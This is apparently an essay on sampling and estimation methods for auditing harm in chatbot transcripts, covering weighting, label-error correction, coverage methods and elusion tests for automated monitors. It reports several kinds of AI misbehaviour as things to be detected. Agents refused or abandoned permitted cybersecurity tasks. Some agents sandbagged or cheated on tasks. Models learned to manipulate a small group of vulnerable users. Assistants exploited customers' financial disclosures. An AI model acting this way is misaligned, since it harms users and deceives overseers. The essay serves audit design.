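A higher exponent worked better in Pinterest's simulation, probably because the simulated scores weren't probabilities. Under the distributions Dobi and colleagues chose, a post with a score of 0.8 had about 260,000 times the odds of violating the policy as one with a score of 0.2. With *γ* = 1 and equal views, the higher-scoring post was only four times as likely to enter the sample. A team should find out what its scores mean before it chooses an exponent.

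Kish's formula can also mislead a team when harm is rare. By that formula, the Neyman sample of 202, 67 and 30 reviews has an effective sample size of 222, but its estimate is as precise as one from about 1,240 random reviews. The formula uses only the weights, so it doesn't reflect the benefit of reading more conversations where harm is common. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) instead defines effective sample size by precision, as in the earlier calculation for several transcripts from one user. That definition is better for comparing designs, but the team needs the labels to estimate it. In Pinterest's simulation of an outdated score, Kish's figure hardly changed while the interval widened, which is why Pinterest also tracks how many violations it finds.

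### From posts to transcripts

Popular posts get thousands of views, but usually only one user sees a conversation with a chatbot. An audit can therefore set *C* to 1 and drop the exponent *ν*, which removes one source of unequal weights. But each label then covers only one view, whereas Pinterest can learn about thousands of views from one label. If the audit is measuring prevalence per response, *C* is instead the number of responses in the conversation.

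The difference in sample size matters more. Pinterest typically uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area. If unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to 8% of the draws, 10,000 labels give an effective sample of 800, while 300 reviews give 24. Pinterest can afford so many labels because a language model applies them at about a twentieth of the cost of human review. A long agent run would cost much more to label than an image with a caption, whether a person or a model reads it.

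The scores may also be worse for chatbot transcripts than for posts. A post that violates a nudity policy is usually easy to recognize, but a wrong medication dose in a friendly chat can be hard to spot without medical knowledge. If a chatbot starts to misbehave in a new way, no one will have trained a score to detect it.

Berlin and Swanda (2026) applied the same kind of weighting to AI conversations in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. For each of three categories of harm, they drew 200 conversations that an automatic system had flagged and 1,000 that it had labeled clean. They weighted the two groups by their shares of all the conversations. They wanted to know how often judge models disagree in realistic traffic, and the flagged conversations alone would have greatly exaggerated that rate.

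### One harmful find in the low band

An unbiased estimator can still give absurd answers. In *The Circus Example*, Basu (1971) imagines a circus owner who wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one. The owner would like to weigh Sambo, an average elephant, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw, so they give Sambo a 99% chance of selection and split the other 1% equally among the other 49. If they draw Sambo, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If they draw Jumbo, the biggest elephant, it is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimates are right on average, but each one is far from the herd's true weight.

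Something similar happens in the example deployment, even with Neyman allocation. The 202 reviews in the low band represent 950,000 conversations, so each stands for about 4,700. Finding one harmful conversation there adds 0.47 percentage points to the estimated overall rate, while the true rate is 0.164%. In the 96% of samples that find none there, the estimate puts the harm in the low band at zero and averages 0.145% overall. Most of the remaining samples find one, and their estimates average about 0.62%, nearly four times the true rate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, list "zero-estimate collapse" among the known failures of methods for estimating the chance of rare model outputs.

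An overconfident score makes this much worse. Suppose the risk score for the low band is one in a million instead of one in 5,000, and the team samples in proportion to the score. On average, only 0.2 of the 300 draws would come from the low band. If a transcript drawn from that band turned out to be harmful, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimate of prevalence would be more than 480%.

The ratio estimator can't exceed 100%, but here it would give about 99%. It also fails when no draw comes from the low band, which happens 82% of the time. The sample then appears to represent only about 50,000 conversations, and the estimated prevalence is typically around 2.9%. The team knows there are a million conversations, so in this case it should divide by that number instead of estimating it.

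A team could cap the weights, which would reduce variance but add some bias. If each low-band review counted for at most 1,000 conversations instead of 4,700, a harmful find would add only 0.1 points. However, the estimate for the low band would then be 79% too low on average, and the score is least helpful in that band.

Reporting an upper limit is more honest. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (Torabi, 2020) describes a system for a large social network where violations can be as rare as one in 100,000 items. On many days, reviewers find none, even in a carefully chosen sample, so the system uses the upper end of the interval. In the example, 202 low-band reviews with no harmful finds give an upper limit of about 1.5% for that band, so harm there could still add up to 1.4 percentage points to overall prevalence. A uniform sample of 300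 with no finds gives a limit of 0.99% for all traffic. Moving reviews to the riskier bands makes the estimate more precise, but it raises the upper limit on harm in the other bands.

Some audits therefore keep a sample chosen without using the score. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 conversations with a mental health chatbot, clinicians read 600 chosen at random, without seeing what a judge model or the safety classifier had flagged. If reviewers find no cases of a problem in 600 random conversations, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.5% on its true rate.

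Li and colleagues mix uniform and score-based sampling in a single draw. They build on *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024), which extends prediction-powered inference by having people label mostly the items where the model is unsure. When the model is overconfident, items it gets wrong can have tiny chances of selection and therefore huge weights. Li and colleagues move the chances toward uniform by an amount that depends on how well the model's uncertainty matches its errors. They tested this on survey and census data, and on three text-labeling tasks where GPT-4o had stated its confidence. The mixture was essentially never worse than either uniform or purely score-based sampling, and sometimes clearly better than both.

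Their guarantee holds only for large samples, and learning how much to mix requires labels. A team with 300 reviews and hardly any harmful finds would have little to learn from. A fixed mixture needs no labels. If half of the selection probability is spread uniformly, as in a lightweight coreset, and half in proportion to the score, no sampled conversation represents more than about 6,700 conversations. In the example, the standard error is then 0.13 points with either the accurate or the overconfident score. Without the uniform half, the overconfident score would give a standard error of 3 points. Pinterest's floor *ε* doesn't offer this protection, because a value like the 0.000001 in its simulation keeps the chances above zero but still allows enormous weights.

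### Wrong labels

So far every label has been correct. Suppose instead that whoever labels the transcripts catches a share *r* of the harmful ones and wrongly marks a share *f* of the harmless ones. The measured prevalence is then

*p*<sub>measured</sub> = *r* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)

If the true prevalence is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the positive labels false. With *r* = 90%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true value. Missing half of the harm could at most halve the estimate, but false positives can inflate it by much more when harm is rare. Pinterest therefore writes its labeling prompts mainly to keep false positives down and treats sudden rises in prevalence as suspect until experts have checked them.

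*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word lists to find abusive user messages in real chat logs. In one extreme case, the list for hate flagged 0.010% of messages, and a judge model rated only 1.3% of a sample of those flags as correct. The study therefore dropped the category from its interpretation.

Solving the equation for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for screening tests:

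*p* = (*p*<sub>measured</sub> − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it when GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a test against known answers, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so *r* was 87.1% and *f* was 3.2%. If it then called 10% of new pairs similar, the corrected figure would be

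(0.100 − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032) = 8.1%

If it called only 3% similar, the result would be negative, and the study would report zero.

Three errors in 94 are too few to estimate *f* precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 9%, and over that range the corrected figure in the example falls from about 11% to 1%. The correction is even less stable in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where one false-positive rate depended on only three labels and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can also widen sharply when *r* is only slightly larger than *f*, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

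If a judge flags nothing, no correction can recover the harm it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on AI agents that carry out transactions, reports that this happened on one of its datasets. The judge's recall was only about 20%, so the lack of flags was almost no evidence that the agents had behaved well.

When harm is rare, the team must measure the false-positive rate *f* very precisely. To measure a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, it would have to check the labels of about 25,000 harmless transcripts. If risky content is harder to label, error rates from a convenient test set will be wrong for the traffic as a whole, so Dobi and colleagues estimate them from a random part of the same weighted sample. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction once *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example deployment,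 that threshold would be about 0.02%.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

Human labels have the same problem, and large weights magnify it. Suppose the reviewers in the example wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful. In the 202 low-band reviews, they would make 0.2 such mistakes on average and correctly identify 0.04 harmful conversations. A "harmful" label in the low band would therefore be five times as likely to be wrong as right, and each one would add 0.47 points to the estimate.

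Real reviewers may well do worse than that. Dobi and colleagues compared single trained reviewers with a majority vote of three, using posts that experts had already labeled. The vote lowered the false-positive rate by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another, so a single reviewer's rate must have been at least that high in each. Those posts probably included many borderline cases, so the rate should be much lower in ordinary traffic, where most conversations are plainly harmless.

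Detailed rules don't guarantee agreement. Berlin and Swanda gave annotators long written definitions, over 300 lines for harassment, and asked them to label conversations from a benchmark of harmful requests. Three annotators disagreed about whether the user intended hate speech in 23 of every 1,000 conversations, and about whether the user intended nonviolent crime in 301 of every 1,000. Three language models reading the same definitions disagreed less often, in about 14 and 84 of every 1,000 respectively, though models can agree with one another and still be wrong.

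A team can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to human reviewers if it has a better standard to compare them with, such as a panel of experts. With only 300 reviews, it is more practical to have two more people read every conversation the first reviewer calls harmful, starting with those from the low band. Few conversations will need this, so it takes little time. To learn how much harm the first reviewer missed, the team would also have to reread some of the conversations marked harmless.

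## Which harms does each method miss?

Rereading can correct a wrong verdict only on a conversation that somebody chose to read. How often harmful conversations are selected depends on the selection method and on what the harm looks like. In the example deployment, 1,000 of the 1,640 harmful conversations are overt and similar to each other, 450 are partly recognizable, and 190 look ordinary.

### The same 300 reviews, chosen seven ways

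The table shows how many harmful conversations of each kind the team can expect among its 300 reviews. Entries without an asterisk follow exactly from the risk bands and the arithmetic of random sampling. Entries with an asterisk also depend on two assumptions about the embedding: the overt harmful conversations form one tight group far from everything else, and the other harmful conversations are spread evenly among harmless ones with nearly the same embeddings.

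| Method | Overt | Partly recognizable | Ordinary-looking | Can the team state a prevalence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Prototypes (MMD-critic) | 0* | 0.14* | 0.06* | No |
| 250 prototypes, 50 criticisms | 1* | 0.11* | 0.05* | No |
| *k*-center | 1* | 0.14* | 0.06* | No |
| Sensitivity sampling, 50 clusters | 3* | 0.13* | 0.06* | Yes |
| Proportional strata | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | Yes |
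| Neyman strata | 6.0 | 0.67 | 0.04 | Yes |

The prototypes include no overt harm because the group falls below the threshold of 1/(2*k*). Criticisms and *k*-center include just one overt conversation because they avoid near-duplicates, but one is enough to reveal a widely shared trick. The six from Neyman allocation also give a rough idea of how common the trick is among high-risk conversations.

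Partly recognizable harm is harder to find. Neyman allocation has a 49% chance of including at least one such conversation, compared with 13% for a simple random sample.

The asterisked figures for overt harm can change a lot with a less helpful embedding. The figure for *k*-center drops to 0 if enough more unusual conversations lie farther out, and the figure for sensitivity sampling could drop to 0.7 if the rough clustering doesn't isolate the overt conversations. Prototypes would do better if the embedding mixed the overt conversations with the 4,000 harmless ones in the high band, because they would then include about 0.30 overt conversations, as a random sample does.

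The Neyman figures depend on the risk score, though not on an embedding. If the trick is new and the score doesn't detect it, all 1,000 overt conversations land in the low band. The 202 reviews there would then include only 0.21 of them on average, fewer than a simple random sample would. *k*-center would still pick one, as long as the group was distinct.

Real classifiers have gaps of this kind. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to group conversations and summarize the groups. The paper compares how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each group with how concerning a Claude model judged it to be. The classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They may have other gaps, because this comparison can't reveal harms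 that both the classifiers and the Claude model miss.

The team can estimate prevalence from the random, stratified and sensitivity samples because it knows every conversation's chance of selection. The standard error for sensitivity sampling here is at best about 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.23 for simple random sampling and 0.11 for Neyman allocation. It would be larger if the clusters varied much in size.

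### Harm that looks ordinary

Every method in the table finds about 0.05 ordinary-looking harmful conversations on average, so it nearly always finds none. Within the low band, neither the risk score nor the embedding separates these conversations from harmless ones, so each review there has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding one. Even if the team used all 300 reviews on the low band, it would find none 94% of the time. It would have to read about 15,000 low-band conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

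Finding no harmful conversations in a sample also rules out very little. If reviewers read 202 low-band conversations and find none harmful, the upper limit on the harm rate in that band is about 1.5%. That still allows about 14,000 harmful conversations, over eight times the true total for the whole deployment. Moving all 300 reviews to the low band would lower the limit only to about 9,400 conversations and leave the other two bands unread.

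These figures assume that reviewers recognize the harm when they read it, which may be optimistic. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service assistants with hidden sales goals in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. In one example, an airline customer says that money is very tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline instructed the model to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. The reply is polite and on topic, so a hurried reviewer could easily mistake it for normal service.

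Sometimes a single sentence from the customer determines whether a reply is exploitative. The researchers replaced customers' disclosures with their opposites, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now," and had two judge models label the replies again. The label changed for 4,226 replies. On these, a detector given only the reply did no better than chance, while one also given the customer's message was right 96% of the time. The original and edited conversations would probably have almost identical embeddings, since they differ by one sentence.

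Judge models without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy at telling exploitative sales pressure from other sales pressure (guessing would give 50%). Detectors trained for the task reached 83%, but they did worse on a kind of vulnerability missing from their training data, so an unfamiliar kind of manipulation could still get a low risk score. These results also come from synthetic exchanges of one message and one reply, and real support chats are messier.

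Selecting transcripts by user complaints may also miss harms. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations in which Claude might distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe signs of this a thumbs-up more often than average, so a team that selected conversations by thumbs-down ratings would tend to miss them. OpenAI describes another case that users might not report, in which someone grows steadily more upset during a conversation that contains no explicit error.

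Stratifying by topic could help auditors find some of this harm. The moderate or severe signs appeared in about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A team that read 40 relationship conversations could expect about three to have such signs, even though each might look like ordinary advice. Severe distortion of beliefs was much rarer, at 0.076% of all conversations, so a random sample of 300 would have only a 20% chance of including a case.

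### Do harmful transcripts cluster?

Coverage methods, such as *k*-center and criticisms, can reliably find harmful conversations only when those conversations lie apart from the rest. Conversations about harmful topics often seem to be separate in this way. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which presents a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, grouped user prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters by their embeddings. Three clusters were about unsafe topics, and two others contained many prompts built from the same template, much like the pasted trick in the example's high band. But the average cluster contained 5% of the prompts, 50 times the share of overt harm in the example, so this is weak evidence that such small groups also lie apart.

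*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful texts written by 23 language models. On its map of the texts' embeddings, most categories of harm form clusters, while fraud and illicit activity are more dispersed. The map contains no harmless texts, so it doesn't show whether a fraudulent invoice lies close to a real one.

Harmful requests are harder to separate from harmless ones when they look legitimate. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tests an embedding-based filter and reports that requests presented as research or education tend to land between the harmful and harmless clusters. At the default threshold, one version of the filter also flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. At that rate, it would flag about 54,000 harmless conversations in the example deployment.

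A team could retrain the embedding model to push harmful and harmless text apart. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) does this, but its classifier still misses many inputs in some harmful clusters. The method therefore pairs each of these clusters with the nearest harmless one and measures a new input's distance to both. This approach requires labeled examples of the harm, which the team won't have for harms it doesn't know about.

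The choice of embedding model can also change which harms a method misses. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) compared the same harmful and harmless audio clips under three encoders, the models that compute embeddings. The two groups overlapped heavily under a speech-recognition encoder, separated moderately under one that used transcripts of the clips, and separated clearly under one that captures acoustic detail. The clear separation had little to do with harm, because the harmful clips came from a speech synthesizer and the harmless ones were recordings of people. A team that tests its embedding on harmful conversations written by staff and harmless ones from real users could likewise mistake a difference in source for a difference in harm.

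An audit is mostly about the chatbot's conduct, which ordinary text embeddings capture poorly. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instructed an embedding model to represent the reasoning style of 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems. The resulting groups still reflected content, such as problems about money or time. They got groups based on style when they instead used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features with readable labels, and kept only the features related to reasoning.

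They then measured how tightly each group clustered in ordinary embedding space, on a scale where a random group scores about 0 and tighter groups score lower. Groups formed by content scored between −15 and −46, and groups formed by style scored between −2 and −4. A coverage method that used the ordinary embedding would barely distinguish transcripts by style.

Ordinary embeddings had the same problem in searches. When the researchers searched for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, the embeddings returned a document about loops, while the autoencoder's features returned one in which the text repeated itself. That result is promising for audits, but about 4,000 of the 65,536 features had no label, possibly because the company that trained the autoencoder had removed many of the harmful ones.

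Behavior is easier to detect in embeddings when the topic stays fixed. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) embedded many replies to the same prompt and found that unsafe replies were mostly separate from safe ones. This may be partly because a refusal reads very differently from an answer. In real traffic, where every conversation has its own topic, the difference between safe and unsafe replies would probably be much harder to detect.

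*FailureScope* (2026) relies mainly on results, grouping benchmark tasks first by which models fail them. This produced more coherent groups than using the tasks' text did. An audit of a single chatbot has no record of failures across models to use.

The team therefore has to decide what to embed. Embedding the topic or the user's request should help the team find openly harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues used a model to describe the topic of each conversation and embedded the descriptions, which recovered the known topics of 19,476 synthetic transcripts with 94% accuracy. To find bad behavior in conversations about harmless topics, the team would need to embed descriptions of what the chatbot did, and those descriptions would have to include the bad behavior.

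An embedding can also miss harm if it covers only part of a conversation. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used only the first ten exchanges of each conversation to identify its topic. That is reasonable for topics, but an embedding of those exchanges would miss any harm that first appears later.

### Harm across several transcripts

Some harm isn't visible in any one transcript. Tamkin and colleagues found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

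Suppose such a network produced 1,000 of the million conversations in the example. A random sample of 300 would include two or more of them only 3.7% of the time, and a reviewer who saw just one would have no reason to suspect anything. Prototypes and *k*-center make this worse because they are designed to avoid picking similar conversations, and here the repetition is the evidence of a network. The team would learn more from the number of conversations near a prototype, and the accounts they came from, than from the prototype.

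Grouping conversations can miss rare harms. Tamkin and colleagues warn that their system isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, may group rare topics badly, and can't prove that a behavior is absent.

Harm can also depend on what the user said in an earlier conversation. Advice to fast may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who mentioned an eating disorder last month. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A judge model rated the safety of the replies in 5,657 health conversations twice, once from the conversation alone and once with a profile of what the user had revealed earlier.

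In each country, 25–26% of the conversations that the judge rated low-risk without the profile became high-risk with the profile. Fitness conversations changed the most. Without the profile, the judge rated 28–38% of them high-risk, which placed them among the safest. With the profile, it rated 55–68% high-risk.

These figures could be too high. Asking a judge whether advice is safe for a person with a list of health problems may make it stricter in general, and some ratings would probably change on a second reading anyway. The researchers had no clinicians check the ratings and didn't observe health outcomes. They also studied only users whose earlier conversations revealed something relevant, and those users' conversations were already riskier than average. Still, the judge lowered its rating about three times as often as it raised it, so random noise alone is unlikely to explain the changes.

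*Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives two cases in which advice scored 5 out of 7 for a generic user but only 2 or 3 for a particular vulnerable user.

To catch this kind of harm, reviewers would have to read a user's conversations together. At 10 conversations per user, 300 reviews would cover only 30 users. This would also expose far more of each person's life to a stranger. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge a similar privacy problem with automatic profiles, and suggest keeping them on the user's device or letting them expire.

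### Harm to a small group of users

A chatbot may treat most people well and a few people badly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward harmful replies. Even when these made up only 2% of users, the models learned to recognize them and behaved harmfully only toward them.

Whether a random sample would reveal this depends on how many conversations are affected. If the 2% accounted for 2% of conversations and every one was harmful, a random sample of 300 would include about six harmful conversations. If only one in 50 of their conversations was harmful, the sample would include an average of 0.12 and usually none.

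People in difficult situations may also receive the worst advice. *HelpBench* (2026) tested 18 models on questions about privacy, safety and security, and the most critical failures concerned people at risk, such as victims of domestic abuse involving technology. Some replies recommended storing a file in an encrypted vault but didn't mention that the original copy would remain on the device. Most readers would see nothing wrong with that advice, but it could endanger someone whose partner searches the device.

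Automatic detection can be weakest for vulnerable customers. Jiang, Li and colleagues trained a detector that missed 15–29% of open models' exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, compared with 8–16% of those to matched customers who weren't vulnerable. They suggest this may be because sympathetic replies also mention the customer's troubles, so they share many words with exploitative ones.

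If the team knows which group to worry about, it can make that group a stratum. Suppose 1,000 of the million conversations come from users in a crisis, and 10% of those conversations are harmful. A simple random sample of 300 from the full million would have about a 3% chance of including any of these harmful conversations. If the team set aside 29 reviews for the group, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But it must be able to identify these users, which could mean inferring something very private about them.

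A team can also remove small groups by accident. In ordinary usage studies, Clio protects privacy by discarding any cluster that comes from too few accounts. Anthropic turns this rule off for safety investigations, but an auditor who received only the summaries from ordinary studies would never see those clusters.

Some coresets for training image classifiers have a similar problem. According to *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection for Vision Model Fine-tuning* (2025), methods that leave out the hardest examples select too few from small classes. A team that removed confusing transcripts before sampling might likewise select too few from people who write unusually.

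### Harm that begins later

If harm starts after the team draws its sample, the sample can't contain it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI system could adopt harmful goals in response to inputs it encounters only in deployment, even if earlier testing showed nothing worrying.

Less dramatic changes are easier to document. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk health conversations rose with each major ChatGPT version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. They couldn't fully separate the model's effect from that of the period when people used it. In *Who's in Charge?*, signs of disempowerment became more common in conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may partly reflect a change in who left ratings. New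 habits can also appear suddenly. Jiang, Sun and colleagues found that OpenAI's models began offering personalized follow-ups with GPT-4.1. That habit is harmless, but a harmful one could appear in the same way.

The team could spread its 300 reviews over a year, reading 25 conversations a month. If a new harm appeared in 1% of conversations in the final month, that month's 25 reviews would have a 22% chance of including a case, while a sample drawn earlier would have no chance. Reading all 300 in the final month would raise the chance to 95%, but the team wouldn't know in advance which month to choose. Monthly samples this small are also weak evidence of safety, since finding no harm in 25 reviews still leaves an upper limit of 11% on the harm rate. Whatever the schedule, those being audited should not be able to predict which conversations will be selected.

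The team could also use a coverage method to look for changes, by keeping the conversations it has already selected and adding each month the new ones that lie farthest from them. This could reveal a new topic or trick soon after it appeared. But if an update made the chatbot give wrong doses in chats about sick pets, the new conversations would lie almost exactly where the old ones did, so the method would probably miss them.

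## How should human reviews and automated reading be combined?

A team that reads 25 conversations a month will miss most new problems, so some AI companies have models read the traffic first. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covers more than 99.9% of their traffic. According to IT Brief UK, people see only the interactions that look problematic, and OpenAI argues that this helps limit broader human review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated review backed by human responders.

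### What automated readers look for

Anthropic's Clio (2024) mainly grouped and summarized conversations. Later work, such as *Who's in Charge?*, also has models judge the chatbot's conduct. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search at OpenAI that doesn't need a list of known faults. Reasoning models look through ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse, then judge whether the chatbot caused it.

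In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete some data without making clear how much. The chatbot wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

If harm were also twice as common among conversations with worsening mood in the example deployment, 300 of them would contain about one harmful conversation, compared with 0.5 in a random sample of the same size. Most of the method's value must therefore come from the models' diagnosis of what went wrong. The search will also tend to miss harm that pleases the user, as in the conversations in *Who's in Charge?* that users rated highly.

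People usually have to read some transcripts before they can tell a model what to look for. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partners, suggests reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. It also recommends sampling transcripts of different lengths, with extra ones from rare but important categories, such as mental health crises. For agents, it suggests reading runs that hit a limit or an error, and successful runs with suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

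In their worked example, agents did worse than expected on cybersecurity exercises. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found that agents had refused to carry out key steps. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, so they had a language model classify each transcript instead. Its labels matched a researcher's on 99.0% of 400 samples. While checking those labels, they noticed agents that had abandoned the task and declared it unsolvable, and changed the definition of refusal to include this.

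The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* summarizes an early study of 6,390 transcripts, in which agents based on nine models attempted 71 exercises of this kind. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages amounted to saying that the task couldn't be solved. These behaviors were so common that even a small random sample would have revealed them.

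Automated readers are less useful when the behavior is rare. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models on agent transcripts that people had already labeled. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all cheating on tasks and about 80% of sandbagging (hiding one's abilities). If an automated reader caught 80% of the harmful conversations in the example deployment at the same false-positive rate, it would correctly flag 1,312 conversations and wrongly flag about 50,000. A team that read 300 of the flagged conversations at random would find about eight harmful ones, compared with the 60 it would find in the high-risk band.

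Hall and Thompson conclude that the models can't yet be trusted to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. That seems right for common misbehavior, but not for harm as rare as the example's, where false positives can make up most of the estimate.

### The elusion test

The team can't learn from flagged conversations alone how many harmful ones the model failed to flag. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's monitor caught every interaction that employees had reported, but that check covers only problems that somebody noticed. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses problems in open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests.

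Lawyers have the same problem when software searches a large collection of documents for those relevant to a case. To find out what the software missed, they read a random sample of the documents it rejected, a check they call an elusion test. The elusion rate *e* is the share of rejected documents that are in fact relevant. If *T* is the number of correct flags and *U* is the number of items without a flag, the share of relevant items that the software caught, its recall, is

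recall = *T* / (*T* + *e* · *U*)

People have to read the conversations the model passed over, because the same model would probably repeat its mistakes if it reread them. A different model may catch some of those mistakes, but the two models could miss some of the same things.

The test works well when relevant items are fairly common. The table compares an invented legal case with the example deployment, which uses the hypothetical judge model from earlier. That model catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In both examples, reviewers read 300 random unflagged items, and the calculation assumes the number of correct flags is known.

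| | Legal documents | Example deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100,000 | 2,310 |
| Correct flags (*T*) | 80,000 | 1,312 |
| Not flagged (*U*) | 900,000 | 997,690 |
| Missed items found among the 300 | 3 | 0 |
| Estimated recall | 90% | 100% |
| 95% lower limit on recall | 78% | 12% |

The lawyers can be fairly confident that their software found most of the relevant documents. The audit team found no harmful conversations in its sample, which is consistent with a judge that catches all of them but also with one that misses seven in eight. This judge misses 328 harmful conversations, or one in about 3,000 of those it doesn't flag, so 91% of samples of that size would contain none. To show that the judge catches at least half of the harmful conversations, the team would need to find none in a sample of about 2,300 unflagged ones. Only 47% of samples that large would be free of them.

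A small elusion test can reveal a very poor detector. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* used a word list and a moderation model to look for abusive or coercive user messages. At least one of the two flagged 4.96% of messages. A person then read 29 messages that neither had flagged and found four missed cases, or 13.8%. If that rate held for all unflagged messages, the misses would make up 13.1% of all messages. Recall would then be at most 27%, even if every flag were correct.

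The 95% interval for the elusion rate is 5.5% to 31%, so that ceiling on recall could be anywhere from 15% to 49%. The calculation also assumes that the 29 messages were a random sample, and the study reports that its other human checks used the first rows of each file. But unless the 29 messages were very unusual, the two detectors together missed more than they caught.

### Samples with different purposes

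An audit that combines flagged, unflagged and random transcripts must keep the results for each group separate. Three datasets from 2026 show that a combined figure can be misleading.

Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCompanion*, studied ten people's conversations with an AI companion to learn how often a good reply depends on something from outside the current thread. In a random sample of 1,169 user messages, only 40 (3.4%) needed such a reply. That was too few to study in detail, so the researchers added 364 more messages of this kind. They calculated the rate only from the random sample; combining the two samples would raise it to 26%. They also collected 434 messages that opened a session and needed nothing from the past, to test whether a system would bring up old matters unnecessarily.

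The mix of cases also affects which method looks best. Behnam and colleagues compared two ways of finding the earlier message that a reply needed. Across the combined data, the five most recent messages included it 96% of the time, while a keyword search found it 24% of the time. When the needed message was far back in the history, those rates were 2% and 25%. An audit team comparing two judge models could likewise reverse their ranking by changing the mix of easy and hard transcripts.

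A sample can also be described incorrectly. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* examined an older collection of 2,000 sentences, half of them supposedly random, that researchers had used to test a word list for grievance. Every sentence in the supposedly random half scored very low on that list, and 985 of the 1,000 scored exactly zero. The list therefore couldn't do better than chance at ranking those sentences, however good it was. Human annotators still found at least slight signs of grievance or a related theme, such as threat or desperation, in 228 of them.

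For its own benchmark, the study fixed the population and drew a random sample before running the word list. It found such signs in 12.9% of the random sentences, compared with 34% in the old collection. Sampling can't explain the whole gap, because the rate was 23% even in the old collection's low-scoring half. The two sets of annotators also worked differently, and those for the old collection saw each sentence without the surrounding post.

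The mistreatment study checked up to 80 flagged messages from each of its word list's eight categories. A judge model confirmed 82% of the flags for attempts to override the chatbot's rules, 12% of those for profanity, and 37.6% of those in the whole sample. The study warns that 37.6% isn't the precision for the full dataset, because small categories had as much influence as large ones. Weighting the categories by their real sizes gives 39.5%. The two figures are close here, but they could easily have been far apart because precision varies so much between categories.

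In one of the study's human checks, a person reviewed 22 messages that only the moderation model had flagged and agreed with the judge model on all of them. However, these messages contained significantly more true cases than the larger set they came from (*p* = 0.005), so the perfect agreement can't be generalized to that set.

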